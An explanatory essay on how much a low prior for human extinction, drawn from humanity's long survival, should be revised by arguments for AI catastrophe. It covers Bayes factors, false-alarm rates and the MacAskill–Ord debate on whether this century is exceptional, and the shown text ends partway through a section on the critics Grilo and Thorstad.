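# How far a low extinction prior should hold against specific arguments for AI catastrophe

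## The 0.1 percent prior and the evidence needed to overturn it

Human extinction (the end or near-end of humanity) caused by artificial intelligence (AI) has no precedent, so forecasters have to estimate its probability indirectly, using an outside view or an inside view. An outside view relies on how often similar events have happened, and the past cases it draws on are its reference class. An inside view relies on the details and causes of the particular case. The outside view suggests an extinction risk near 0.1 percent per century, because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. People who take the inside view, reasoning from what AI systems more capable than humans might do, often arrive at 5 or 10 percent, and some at 50.

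The 0.1 percent figure is a prior, the probability that a person holds before considering a given piece of evidence. It is a survival prior because it is based on how long humanity, or species like it, have survived. Optimists about AI hold that it should stay roughly where it is until somebody produces extraordinary evidence. In *Epistemics*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) applies Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence to the claim that humanity faces a very high existential risk (a risk of extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects). He reasons that an extraordinary claim starts out unlikely and stays unlikely without extraordinary evidence, so a few suggestive considerations are not enough. In *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, the commentator daveshap applies the maxim specifically to the claim that AI will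 probably kill everyone, which he thinks has very little evidence behind it.

Their opponents reply that AI is unlike the hazards humanity has outlived, and that a specific, step-by-step argument for how AI could cause catastrophe is itself strong evidence. Thorstad puts no number on "extraordinary", but it is possible to do so, and the disagreement then becomes much narrower than the slogans suggest.

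### Where the figure comes from

The figure goes back to a paper on natural hazards, *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*. In it, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) asked how high the yearly rate of natural extinction could be, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. They assumed a constant rate μ, so the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt), and a high rate would make surviving 200,000 years very unlikely. They compared candidate rates by how probable each one makes that survival, against a negligible baseline rate of one in a hundred million a year.

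"An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" tests possible extinction rates against humanity's 200,000 years of survival. A rate of 1 in 87,000 a year makes that survival a tenth as probable as the baseline rate does, and the paper concludes "with modest confidence" that the true rate is lower. A rate of 1 in 14,000 makes it a million times less probable, which rules that rate out for practical purposes. Over a century, the two rates give extinction probabilities of 0.115 percent and about 0.7 percent. The 0.1 percent prior in the AI debate is the first of these, rounded down.

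So 0.1 percent is an upper bound and a generous estimate of natural risk. If the risk had been 0.1 percent in every century, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would have been 0.999 to the power 2,000, or 13.5 percent, which makes our survival somewhat lucky but not absurd. At 1 percent per century, the chance falls to about two in a billion. Other records suggest a rate below 0.1 percent. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo* two million years ago, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues get a bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 0.01 percent per century. The highest fossil-based rate they cite for mammals is about 0.02 percent per century. An optimist could fairly defend a natural rate of 0.01 percent and ask for ten times as much evidence.

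Humanity's survival record could make extinction look less likely than it is, because only survivors can observe that record. If humans always needed, say, 195,000 years to develop science, every scientist would look back on at least that long a record, however dangerous the world had been. The paper models this possible bias in four ways. If science can arise by chance at a constant rate, correcting for the bias less than doubles the bounds, because in a very dangerous world the few who survived to develop science would have done so early and would see a short record. The bound fails if early science is nearly impossible. The paper considers that implausible, partly because signs of modern human behaviour in Africa go back as far as 164,000 years, long before the same behaviour spread through Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago.

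More seriously, the bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, so it deliberately excludes nuclear weapons, engineered climate change and AI. An example in the paper shows how such risks could exceed the bound. John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction, the risk in that year was more than four times the 1-in-14,000 bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made extinction risks are probably greater than natural ones, and they name artificial general intelligence among the future technologies whose dangers people should be slow to dismiss.

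Using 0.1 percent as a prior for AI requires assuming that total risk this century, including from human-made hazards, resembles the natural risk of earlier centuries, a premise the paper does not supply. Some support for it comes from the 2025 review *Extinction of the human species*, which points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across the whole range of environments people inhabit, despite their efforts to respond. That is hard to do by any means, old or new. But the same review describes how technology in the last century created weapons that earlier humans never faced, and expects worse ones.

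### Odds and Bayes factors

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest when stated in odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 0.1 percent means odds of 1 to 999. The strength of a piece of evidence is its Bayes factor, or likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds before the evidence by the Bayes factor gives the odds after it.

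*new odds = prior odds × Bayes factor*

Evidence with a factor of 10 moves the survival prior from odds of 1:999 to 10:999, which is a probability of 10 ÷ (10 + 999), or about 1 percent. A factor of 100 gives 9.1 percent, a factor of 111 gives 10 percent (odds of 1:9), and a factor of 999 gives even odds. While the probability is small, the factor roughly multiplies the probability itself. At higher probabilities, the same factor multiplies it by less.

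The table lists the factor that each forecast for the coming century requires. The middle column of factors uses a prior of 0.1 percent. Of the columns on either side, one uses the lower rate that the longer record of *Homo* suggests, and the other uses 0.7 percent, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat as almost impossible to exceed.

| Forecast | Odds | Factor from 0.01% | Factor from 0.1% | Factor from 0.7% |
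|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 101 | 10 | 1.4 |
| 5% | 1 to 19 | 526 | 53 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1,111 | 111 | 16 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 9,999 | 999 | 142 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 89,991 | 8,991 | 1,277 |

The middle column gives the Bayes factor implied by each forecast. Somebody who accepts the survival prior and still gives extinction a 10 percent chance is implicitly saying that the evidence favours extinction by 111 to 1. A 5 percent forecast requires a factor of 53, and the claim that daveshap attacks, that AI will *probably* kill everyone, requires more than 999. An objection that succeeds against "probably" may still leave a 5 percent forecast plausible, but people on both sides of the argument tend to conflate the two claims.

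Odds are also easy to confuse with probabilities. A forum post, *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, starts from a probability of 13 percent, counts all the weak arguments together as one bit of evidence (a factor of 2), and reports a result of 30 percent. A probability of 13 percent corresponds to odds of 0.149. Doubling those odds gives 0.299, which is a probability of 23 percent. The reported 30 percent seems to be the doubled odds misread as a probability.

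The post is more careful than many people in counting the weak arguments only once, since it judges that most of them reword a single argument. Bayes factors multiply only when each piece of evidence adds something new given the others. Seven separate findings, each with a factor of 2, would give a combined factor of 128 and raise a probability of 0.1 percent to just over 11 percent, while seven phrasings of one such finding would raise it only to about 0.2 percent.

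### Matching the prior to the forecast

Before comparing a forecast with the prior, one has to put both on the same period. Under a constant rate, a risk of 0.1 percent per century becomes, over h years,

*1 − 0.999^(h/100)*

which is almost exactly 0.001 percent for each year. Ten years get 0.01 percent and 25 years get 0.025 percent. The effect on the implied factor is large. A forecast of 10 percent over a century implies a factor of 111, the same 10 percent over 25 years implies about 440, and over ten years it implies about 1,110. Anyone who set a ten-year forecast against the unscaled century prior would understate the claimed strength of the evidence tenfold.

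Only the prior should be scaled in proportion to the length of the period. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent for the century need not put it at 1 percent for the next decade, since they may expect most of the danger to fall within a few years, around the arrival of some particular capability. A constant rate suits natural hazards because they have no such schedule.

Some forecasts specify no time period. In 2023 Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, and 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species. The median answer was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), in which an audience at Harvard University answered a version of the same question. If the researchers' answers are read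 as forecasts for one century, the median implies a factor of 53 and the mean a factor of 193. The Harvard audience, a self-selected group, had a mean of 50.5 percent before the event, which implies a factor of about 1,000.

These factors are rough because respondents may have had different time horizons in mind. Someone thinking of the next 500 years should start from a higher prior and needs less evidence, while someone thinking of the next 20 needs more. The prior is also for extinction alone, but existential catastrophe includes permanent disempowerment without extinction, which the survival record does not count. Catastrophe in a narrower sense, the death of over 10 percent of people within five years, would need its own prior.

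### False alarms

A factor of 111 is small by the standard of Mark Xu's *Strong Evidence is Common*, which argues that people encounter extraordinary evidence every day. When Xu tells a stranger his name, the stranger starts from prior odds of perhaps one in a million that a given person is called Mark Xu, and ends up willing to bet at 20 to 1 that his driving licence says so. Hearing the name has shifted the odds by a factor of 20 million. Looking up a capital city on Wikipedia has a similar effect. On this view, nobody should treat a low prior as insurmountable.

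The arithmetic is right, but the example works because hardly anyone gives a false name to a stranger, and almost none of those who do would pick "Mark Xu". A commenter under Xu's post observed that few people would have believed him if he had introduced himself as Lee Kuan Yew, the founding prime minister of Singapore. Jokers and liars choose that name far more often than they would by chance. If one person in a thousand were an identity thief with a perfect forged licence, as another commenter imagined, inspecting a licence could never make anyone more than 99.9 percent sure of a name. *Weak Evidence is Common*, a half-serious reply to Xu, gives an example at the opposite extreme. Nearly everyone who is asked whether they are evil will say no, including evil people, so the answer shifts the odds by a factor of less than 2.

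The same test applies to arguments about AI. If a persuasive, detailed argument for AI-caused extinction has survived some expert criticism, its weight as evidence depends on how likely such an argument would be to exist in a world where AI will cause extinction, compared with a world where it won't. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the argument would exist with probability 0.9 in a doomed world and 0.2 in a safe one, the Bayes factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.2, or 4.5, and the probability of extinction rises from 0.1 percent to 0.45 percent. If safe worlds produce such an argument only one time in a thousand, the factor is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, and the probability rises from 0.1 percent to 47 percent.

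The argument is identical in both cases, and equally persuasive. Only the false-alarm rate differs, and rereading the argument won't reveal it. A higher probability in the doomed world can't make up for a high false-alarm rate, since raising that probability from 0.9 to 1 would lift the factor only from 4.5 to 5. For the argument to raise the survival prior from 0.1 to 10 percent, safe worlds would have to produce an equally persuasive argument less than about 0.8 percent of the time. The obvious place to look for that rate is the record of earlier warnings that came with a mechanism.

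Estimating this probability requires counting every way in which the claim could be false. *How to Inflate your Bayes Factor with Nothing*, a post by the blogger bblais, works through the formula with the "not true" side split into separate options, and the 0.2 above can be split the same way. Suppose a fifth of safe worlds contain a clever community strongly drawn to stories of doom, which produces a persuasive argument with probability 0.9, and in the other four fifths the probability is 0.025. The weighted average is 0.18 + 0.02, or 0.2. A forecaster who forgot about the worlds with the clever community would divide 0.9 by 0.025 and get a factor of 36, eight times too large. A sceptic who considered only those worlds would get a factor of 1 and conclude that the argument provides no evidence.

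Doubts about motive should also go into the false-alarm rate. The Arbital entry *Extraordinary claims* describes a stranger who offers to rent out a flat in New York. The possibility of a scam weakens his word as evidence, but it does not make owning a flat in New York improbable. Similarly, if researchers gain funding or attention from alarming conclusions, a sceptic should raise the false-alarm rate without also lowering the prior, because doing both would count the same suspicion twice.

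### A prior with two parts

So far the prior has been a single number, as though every century belonged to one kind. Almost nobody is sure of that. A mixture prior divides its weight between hypotheses, and a simple one, again with invented numbers, gives 99 percent weight to the hypothesis that this century is like earlier ones and carries a risk of 0.1 percent, and 1 percent weight to the hypothesis that it is exceptional and carries a risk of 10 percent. The total is

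*0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10% = 0.199%*

or 0.2 percent. About half of it comes from a hypothesis to which the forecaster gives a weight of only one in a hundred.

Suppose new evidence is 50 times more likely in an exceptional century than in an ordinary one, and that it affects the extinction estimate only by changing the probability that this century is exceptional. The odds that the century is exceptional rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of 33.6 percent. The total extinction risk becomes 0.336 × 10% plus 0.664 × 0.1%, or about 3.4 percent. To reach that figure, a forecaster with a single-number prior of 0.1 percent would need evidence about 35 times more likely if extinction occurs than if it does not.

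However strong it is, evidence that the century is exceptional can raise the total risk to at most 10 percent, because that is the risk if the exceptional hypothesis is true. To go higher, a forecaster needs evidence about what happens within such a century, such as whether developers can control systems more capable than themselves. Rapid progress in AI is evidence that the century is exceptional, but on its own it is much weaker evidence that the century ends badly. Arguments for catastrophe often conflate the two claims.

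The survival record is strong evidence about one part of the mixture, the risk in ordinary centuries, but it is evidence about the risk in exceptional centuries only if some have already occurred. Surviving 2,000 ordinary centuries has a probability of 13.5 percent if each carries a 0.1 percent risk and two in a billion if each carries a 1 percent risk, so the record favors the lower figure by a factor of about 70 million. Two people might agree about ordinary centuries but disagree about whether an exceptional one carries a risk of 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If no past century was exceptional, both assign the same probability to the 2,000-century run, and the record favors neither figure. If 20 of the 2,000 had been exceptional, with a 10 percent risk in each, the chance of surviving all 20 would be 12 percent, and the record would favor the lower figure by a factor of about 8. No earlier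 century had advanced AI, so a forecaster who thinks this century is exceptional for that reason has no past cases to count.

Arbital makes a related point with carbon dioxide. Imagine a country where the average summer temperature has never passed 30 degrees, and physicists who know that carbon dioxide traps heat. The temperature record is an effect of physical causes and doesn't change how the gas absorbs infrared light, so if the gas builds up, the average will probably pass 30 degrees. A long run of survival is the same kind of surface regularity, and a known mechanism that would end it should count for more than the run itself. On Arbital's account, a claim is extraordinary when it includes unsupported detail or conflicts with deep, well-tested generalisations, not when its consequences are extreme.

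The principle seems sound, but it is less clear how far it helps the case for AI catastrophe, because nobody has measured the behaviour of systems far more capable than humans the way physicists have very precisely measured that of carbon dioxide. Arbital's own complaint about unsupported detail also applies to a specific argument with several untested steps.

That leaves very little evidence to constrain the exceptional hypothesis, so the number attached to it could be too high or too low. Toby Ord, who co-wrote the survival paper, has remarked that asteroids might at first look like a very plausible way to go extinct, but humanity has lasted 2,000 centuries without a fatal one. Newer risks have no comparable record that could lower their estimates. In *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks*, Michael Dickens (2020) quotes the remark and considers whether recent risks may look larger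 only because people start with inflated guesses and have no data to correct them. Dickens does not accept this explanation, because present-day technology and globalisation have no parallel, which makes most of human history a poor reference class, and because the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war more than once. This is a good reason to keep an exceptional hypothesis in the mixture, but no particular reason to assign it 10 percent rather than 1 or 50.

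The result is just as sensitive to the starting weight on that hypothesis. With the same evidence and the same 10 percent, a starting weight of 0.1 percent gives a total of about 0.6 percent, and a starting weight of 10 percent gives 8.5 percent. William MacAskill and Ord disagree largely about that weight. MacAskill thinks the evidence for an exceptional century falls short of what such an unlikely claim requires, and Ord does not.

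## MacAskill and Ord on whether this century is exceptional

The disagreement between the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began on an internet forum. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill (2019) argued that people should be very slow to believe that the long-run future depends crucially on this century. Ord replied in the comments that the argument depended on a badly chosen prior. MacAskill (2020) then reworked the post into a book chapter, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* He took the phrase "hinge of history" from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who believed that we do live at such a time.

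### A prior about influence

MacAskill's claim is about influence rather than extinction. He calls a time influential if someone trying to improve the long-run future could do a lot of expected good by spending a unit of resources then instead of investing it for later. That depends on how much is at stake and on whether people know enough to act well. A hunter-gatherer who had the chance to shape the whole human future but no way of knowing it would not count as influential.

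A century can therefore be dangerous without being influential, if a catastrophe is likely and nobody can prevent it. It can also be influential and safe, for instance if people are writing the constitution of a lasting world government. So MacAskill's prior cannot simply replace the 0.1 percent survival prior. It bears on AI because, on two common views, this century is both dangerous and influential. On the "time of perils" view, extinction risk has been unusually high since the invention of nuclear weapons, and will fall once people grow wiser or settle other planets. On the "value lock-in" view, the first AI far more intelligent than humans will permanently set the course of the future, according to its own goals or those of whoever controls it. MacAskill associates this second view with Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), and with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

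MacAskill sets the prior by treating us as a random draw from all the people who will ever live. If civilisation lasts n centuries, the probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n. In the post he estimated n by assuming a 0.01 percent chance that civilisation lasts a trillion years, or 10 billion centuries, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. Earlier centuries have more future people to affect, so he also considered only the first tenth of that span, which gave a prior of 1 in 100,000.

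The chapter counts people instead of centuries. If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. With only a hundred trillion to come, it is one in a hundred million, about the chance of winning a lottery.

Ordinary evidence can often overcome a very low prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet someone who deals the cards face up rightly believes what they see. MacAskill thinks that believing we live at the hinge of history is more like believing you have dealt a pack in perfect order, from two to ace in each suit. A fair shuffle is as likely to produce that order as any other, but an unshuffled pack is far more likely to be in it, so the dealer should conclude that the pack wasn't shuffled.

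MacAskill calls the belief that this century is exceptional "fishy", meaning that some reasonably plausible alternative would explain the evidence better. The alternative here is that we are reasoning badly. Current events are more vivid than past or future ones, and people who want the world to do more about extinction, among whom he includes himself, may overstate the danger without noticing. He also quotes Li Si, a Chinese statesman of the third century BC, who urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the rival states because this was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

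### The yardsticks for evidence

Raising a probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10,000, and starting from 1 in 100 million takes about 10 million. MacAskill offers two yardsticks for judging such numbers. A randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the weakest result that researchers conventionally call significant, gives a factor of around 3 under reasonable assumptions. Statisticians who follow Harold Jeffreys call a factor of 100 "decisive". (A footnote in the chapter defines the Bayes factor as the odds *after* the evidence, but this is a slip, and the calculations use the standard meaning.)

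The arguments in *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) are informal. They do not rest on data, because they concern the future, and they mostly do not extrapolate trends or rely on well-understood mechanisms. Few outside critics had examined them in depth when MacAskill wrote. He finds it hard to see why they should count for much more than the trial, let alone three million times as much.

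The same yardsticks give a much less sceptical answer when applied to the survival prior. The trial's factor of 3 raises it only to 0.3 percent, but the factor of 100 for "decisive" evidence raises it to almost 10 percent. MacAskill's case against the hinge of history is strong because no informal argument could plausibly supply a factor of 10 million. An optimist who borrows his reasoning to dismiss a 10 percent extinction risk has to show that the arguments about AI are closer in strength to the trial than to "decisive" evidence, because the low prior alone does not rule that risk out.

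MacAskill himself moves a long way from his prior. In a footnote to the 2019 post, he puts his probability for the hinge of history between 0.1 and 1 percent, which he says feels "very made-up and very unstable". With a prior of 1 in 100,000, that range implies a Bayes factor between 100 and 1,000. He updates on general facts about the present, such as how early we are in history, that we all live on one planet, and how fast the economy is growing.

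The growth argument shows how one fact can raise the prior a hundredfold. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, there would be 10^19 economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy, so growth like today's has to stop well before then. Someone who thinks it only 10 percent likely that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should therefore give at least a 10 percent chance that it falls in the 10,000 years around the present. Spread evenly, that is 0.1 percent for each century, compared with the prior of 1 in 100,000.

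The post *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?* regrets that the chapter leaves out MacAskill's own figures. In a later exchange of comments, Gregory Lewis pressed MacAskill on this and pointed out that moving from the chapter's 1 in 100 million to 0.1 percent means multiplying the probability by about 100,000. If a few informal considerations can justify that much of an increase, Lewis asked, why be so sure that a detailed argument about a particular danger could not justify the rest? MacAskill confirmed that his central estimate was closer to 0.1 percent than to one in a million, and that general facts about the present accounted for the difference. Lewis's question seems to me the right one, but it is only a reason to doubt that there is a limit on how far evidence can raise the estimate, and it does not show how strong the argument about AI is.

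### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates about a 1 in 6 chance that humanity suffers an existential catastrophe in the next century. He puts the risk from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human interests) at about 1 in 10, and the risk from all natural causes together at about 1 in 10,000. The natural figure is a tenth of the 0.1 percent prior, so Ord does take humanity's record of survival into account.

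Ord can accept both numbers because he applies that record only to natural hazards. He thinks human-made risks overtook natural ones only when nuclear weapons arrived. For AI, he starts from a roughly even chance that someone will build systems this century that can outperform people at almost every task, which he takes to be the typical expert view. If the danger comes only from such systems, an overall risk of 1 in 10 implies a risk of 1 in 5 if they are built.

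Ord argues for a figure of that size on the grounds that humans control their future because of abilities no other species can match, and that researchers have found it hard to give AI systems the right goals. He concludes that it would take some confidence to assume people would stay in charge of agents that outperform them in every area. He offers his estimates as orders of magnitude, and any of them could easily be three times too high or too low.

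Reaching Ord's 1 in 10 for AI from the survival prior requires a Bayes factor of 111, and reaching his total of 1 in 6 requires 200. Ord, however, treats AI as a separate hazard and adds its risk to the rest instead of multiplying the natural odds. This amounts to a mixture prior with half its weight on an exceptional century. It is a sound way to avoid misusing the survival record, but the 1 in 5 risk from AI in such a century rests on judgement, so MacAskill's complaint about informal arguments still applies to it.

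### A prior weighted towards early centuries

In his comments on the post, Ord agreed that if MacAskill's prior were right, the evidence probably could not overcome it, but he objected to spreading the probability evenly over time. Extinction and permanent lock-in can each happen only once, so if every century carries the same chance of such an event, the probability that it first happens in a given century is lower for later centuries.

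When nobody knows the fixed chance, Ord uses Laplace's law of succession. It starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then takes account of how many periods have passed without the event. After n such periods, the probability that it happens in the next is

*1 / (n + 2)*

Ord prefers Jeffreys's variant, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and yields 1/(2n + 2). After 2,000 quiet centuries, the first formula gives 1 in 2,002 and Jeffreys's gives 1 in 4,002.

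So far this is slightly below the survival prior. But Ord counts human lives instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, so by that measure the coming century is a twentieth of human history, and the probability of a pivotal event rises to about 5 percent, or 2.5 percent on the variant. Another commenter counted the total years people have lived and got between 1 in 14 and 1 in 7.

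The table compares these priors and shows how much each conclusion depends on its prior. The priors are for different claims, so they do not directly conflict.

| Prior | Claim | Starting probability | Factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, counting people | We are among the million most influential people | 1 in 100 million | 11 million |
| MacAskill, counting centuries | This century is the most influential | 1 in 100,000 | 11,111 |
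| Ord, counting centuries | A pivotal event happens this century | 1 in 2,002 | 222 |
| Survival prior | Humanity goes extinct this century | 1 in 1,000 | 111 |
| Ord, counting lives | A pivotal event happens this century | 1 in 20 | 2.1 |

Counting by lives instead of centuries cuts the evidence needed by a factor of about a hundred. This would be a mistake for asteroids, because population doesn't affect how often they hit, but it is more reasonable for dangers that people invent, since more people invent more things. The 5 percent covers every kind of pivotal event, including a permanent change for the better, so it is not a prior for extinction.

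MacAskill replied that Ord was assigning a prior to a lock-in or extinction event happening this century, while he was assigning one to this being the most influential time ever. He showed that Laplace's rule gives strange results for his own question. The first person to live would have to be 50 percent confident of being the strongest person in history, even knowing that billions would follow. If there were only ever three people, their probabilities of being the most influential would add up to 3/4, when they should add up to 1 because one of them has to be.

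The answer also depends on whether one starts counting from the first humans, the first mammals or the start of the industrial revolution. The rule also gives the same probability to a lock-in of Kantian values, a lock-in of fascist values and a lock-in of any values at all. In a footnote to the chapter, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring and adds that it would have led one to expect the most influential people to be in the past.

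Ord accepted some of this. He would not use Laplace's rule for superlatives such as strength, where one person's turn does not prevent another's. For overlapping events, he would first ask how long each should take to reach a 50 percent chance, and use the rule only to account for the passage of time. He described the rule as an illustration of a weaker claim, that the prior should fall over time. MacAskill agreed that early people are more likely to be influential, but he and Ord still disagreed about how steeply the prior should fall.

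Ord also argued that MacAskill's method proves too much. If this were humanity's last century, it would probably also be among the most influential. A tiny prior on its being so influential therefore implies a tiny probability of extinction this century, however good the evidence of danger. Ord thought that assuming from the start that civilisation will probably last was at least as fishy as the belief MacAskill disputed, that this century is exceptionally influential.

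However, Ord's use of Laplace's rule implies that the chance of getting through the past 2,000 centuries without a pivotal event was only 1 in 2,001, which he conceded "reflects poorly on the prior". A commenter suggested splitting the initial weight among several priors, so that the uneventful centuries would count against those that predicted an early event. Ord agreed that this could reduce or even remove the advantage of his approach.

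Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to Laplace's rule, applied by counting lives, and to a rival hypothesis on which pivotal events almost never happen. Measured in lives, history so far amounts to about 20 periods the size of the coming century. The rule gives a 1 in 21 chance that none of them contains a pivotal event, while the rival makes this almost certain, so the past record cuts the rule's weight from 50 percent to about 4.5 percent. The rule also gives about a 4.5 percent chance of a pivotal event in the coming century, which makes the overall probability roughly 0.2 percent. Another participant, who averaged over several simple patterns of influence, got 2 percent for the next ten centuries together, which is also 0.2 percent each. On these figures, an outside view that takes the early centuries into account stays quite close to the survival prior.

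### Survival as a hidden assumption

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, accepted most of MacAskill's reasoning. He agreed that if the hinge of history were as improbable as MacAskill says, believing in it would be fishy and the available evidence would be too weak. He rejected only the premise that it is so improbable, partly by working out what that premise implies about extinction.

For civilisation to have a 0.01 percent chance of lasting a trillion years, a constant risk of extinction would have to be about one in a billion per century. Even if the risk varies, no more than about 9,200 of the 10 billion centuries could carry a risk of at least 0.1 percent. So an optimist who puts this century's risk at 0.1 percent, and also accepts that chance of a trillion-year future, already believes that at most about one century in a million is as dangerous as this one. MacAskill's revised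 wording applies the prior of 1/n only *if* civilisation lasts n centuries. The prior then implies nothing about the risk of extinction, so it can no longer be evidence that the risk is low.

Shlegeris thought the main coincidence was living so early. If trillions of trillions of people are to come, being among the first 100 billion or so is already astonishing, and we can observe that we are. By his count, about a tenth of those early people are alive now, so being in the most influential century is only ten times more surprising than being early at all. Early people could easily have unusual influence, because a single disaster can reach everyone on one planet but not a civilisation spread across distant galaxies. If the coincidence needs explaining, he would sooner doubt that the future is long, or that we are living outside a computer simulation, than that early people have unusual influence.

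MacAskill answered that there are many ways we could fail to be at the most influential time. We might have mistaken values or choose the wrong projects, and he found it odd to put almost all the weight on a short future. He added that even a hugely influential century could come before a more influential one, in which case altruists should save their money for the later one. That is a reasonable answer about when to spend money, but it doesn't change the probability of extinction.

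Andreas Mogensen, another Oxford philosopher, raised a more formal objection. In the chapter, the hinge of history claim is that we are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will live. Mogensen pointed out in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022) that this makes humanity's survival part of the claim. Anyone certain of the claim would therefore see no urgency in preventing extinction this century, whereas Parfit thought preventing it was urgent because we live at the hinge.

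Mogensen's repair requires only that the *expected* number of future people is astronomical. If N is the number of present and future people, in millions, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, written E(1/N). This can be much larger than 1/E(N), because a few enormous futures dominate the average population E(N) and short ones barely affect it. Mogensen supposes a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. That possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is at least 13 orders of magnitude above MacAskill's one in a million trillion.

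Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that this century is the last and a 90 percent chance that the future, this century included, lasts a million centuries. The expected number of centuries, E(N), is then about 900,000, and 1/E(N) is roughly 0.0001 percent. But E(1/N) is just over 10 percent, because the last century is automatically the most influential of those that remain. Calculating the prior on influence requires a probability of extinction, so anyone who uses a tiny prior on influence to argue that extinction is unlikely is reasoning in a circle.

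The argument still fails if we compare ourselves with people in the past. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000. But Mogensen points out that MacAskill thinks we have more influence than any earlier generation. MacAskill's second argument depends on this view, since he reasons that influence has grown along with scientific and moral knowledge since 1600 and will probably keep growing. Mogensen doubts that MacAskill distinguishes spending from investing clearly enough to support this second argument, and in any case it concerns when altruists should act.

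### Evidence with a known error rate

MacAskill's doubt about the evidence is the part of his case that survives. Mark Xu's *Strong Evidence is Common* (2021) seems to point the other way, since hearing a stranger's name can shift the odds by a factor of 20 million, far more than the "decisive" 100. But what strangers say about their names has a known, low error rate, while nobody knows the error rate of arguments about the long-run future, most of which have not yet had time to turn out right or wrong. *Weak Evidence is Common* illustrates the contrast with headlines from *The Onion*, a satirical newspaper, which have the same form as sentences in an encyclopedia but are worth almost nothing as evidence because readers know where they come from.

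One of Xu's less familiar examples fits the AI debate better. Xu supposes that only the top 1 percent of stock market traders make a profit, and asks how much evidence a trader would need to be 50 percent sure of being among them. The answer is a factor of 99, close to the 111 that a 10 percent extinction risk requires. (Xu says 200, which would make the trader about 67 percent sure.) Xu thinks such evidence might be easy to get. Satvik Beri, who works in data science, replied that it is not, because a strategy can do well for a year simply by suiting that year's market, and studies of hedge fund managers have found that five years of results do not predict the next. Evidence this strong is easy to get from a source known to be reliable, but very hard to establish when skill is difficult to distinguish from luck.

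Another commenter, Marcello Herreshoff, made a distinction that helps the other side. Large Bayes factors are more common when evidence makes an improbable idea worth considering than when it makes a plausible idea nearly certain. Raising the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent is the first kind of change. A strong argument might justify that increase but still fall far short of justifying 90 percent.

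MacAskill tried once to estimate the error rate, in the 2019 post. He assumed that if this were the hinge of history, we would certainly see apparent evidence of it. If it were not, he put the chance of seeing equally convincing evidence at about 0.01, as though one of the past hundred centuries had looked that momentous to the people living in it. Dividing 1 by 0.01 gives a Bayes factor of 100. He considered even this generous to the hinge hypothesis, because the rise of Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the two world wars might all have seemed as momentous at the time, along with many events since forgotten.

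If ten centuries in the hundred had looked like the hinge, the factor would fall to 10. But MacAskill was counting times that seemed momentous. A Christian of the first century or a Protestant of the sixteenth could easily have thought history was at a turning point without any account of how a new technology would kill everyone. Few warnings before the twentieth century included such an account, so his count is weak evidence about the false-alarm rate for arguments about AI.

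## Two critics who keep the probability low: Grilo and Thorstad

MacAskill needed only general facts about the present to move far above his prior. Vasco Grilo, who posts quantitative estimates on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible), considers AI and arrives at an estimate below the survival prior. David Thorstad, the philosopher who applies Sagan's maxim to existential risk, stays close to that prior. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred, and the best objection to Grilo's hardly affects Thorstad's.

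### A tenth of the mammal rate

Grilo gave his reasoning briefly in a forum exchange about a bet on whether AI would kill everyone. A mammal species usually lasts about a million years, so he started from an extinction risk of one in a million (10^−6) a year. No argument for a much higher figure had convinced him, and he wanted to see a detailed quantitative model. He then guessed that the risk from AI is about a tenth of the mammal rate, or 10^−7 a year, because humans currently have tight control over AI development.

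Over a century, the mammal rate comes to 0.01 percent and Grilo's rate for AI to 0.001 percent. Relative to the 0.1 percent prior, his forecast implies a Bayes factor of about 1/100. One factor of ten comes from starting with mammals, and the other from his guess about control.

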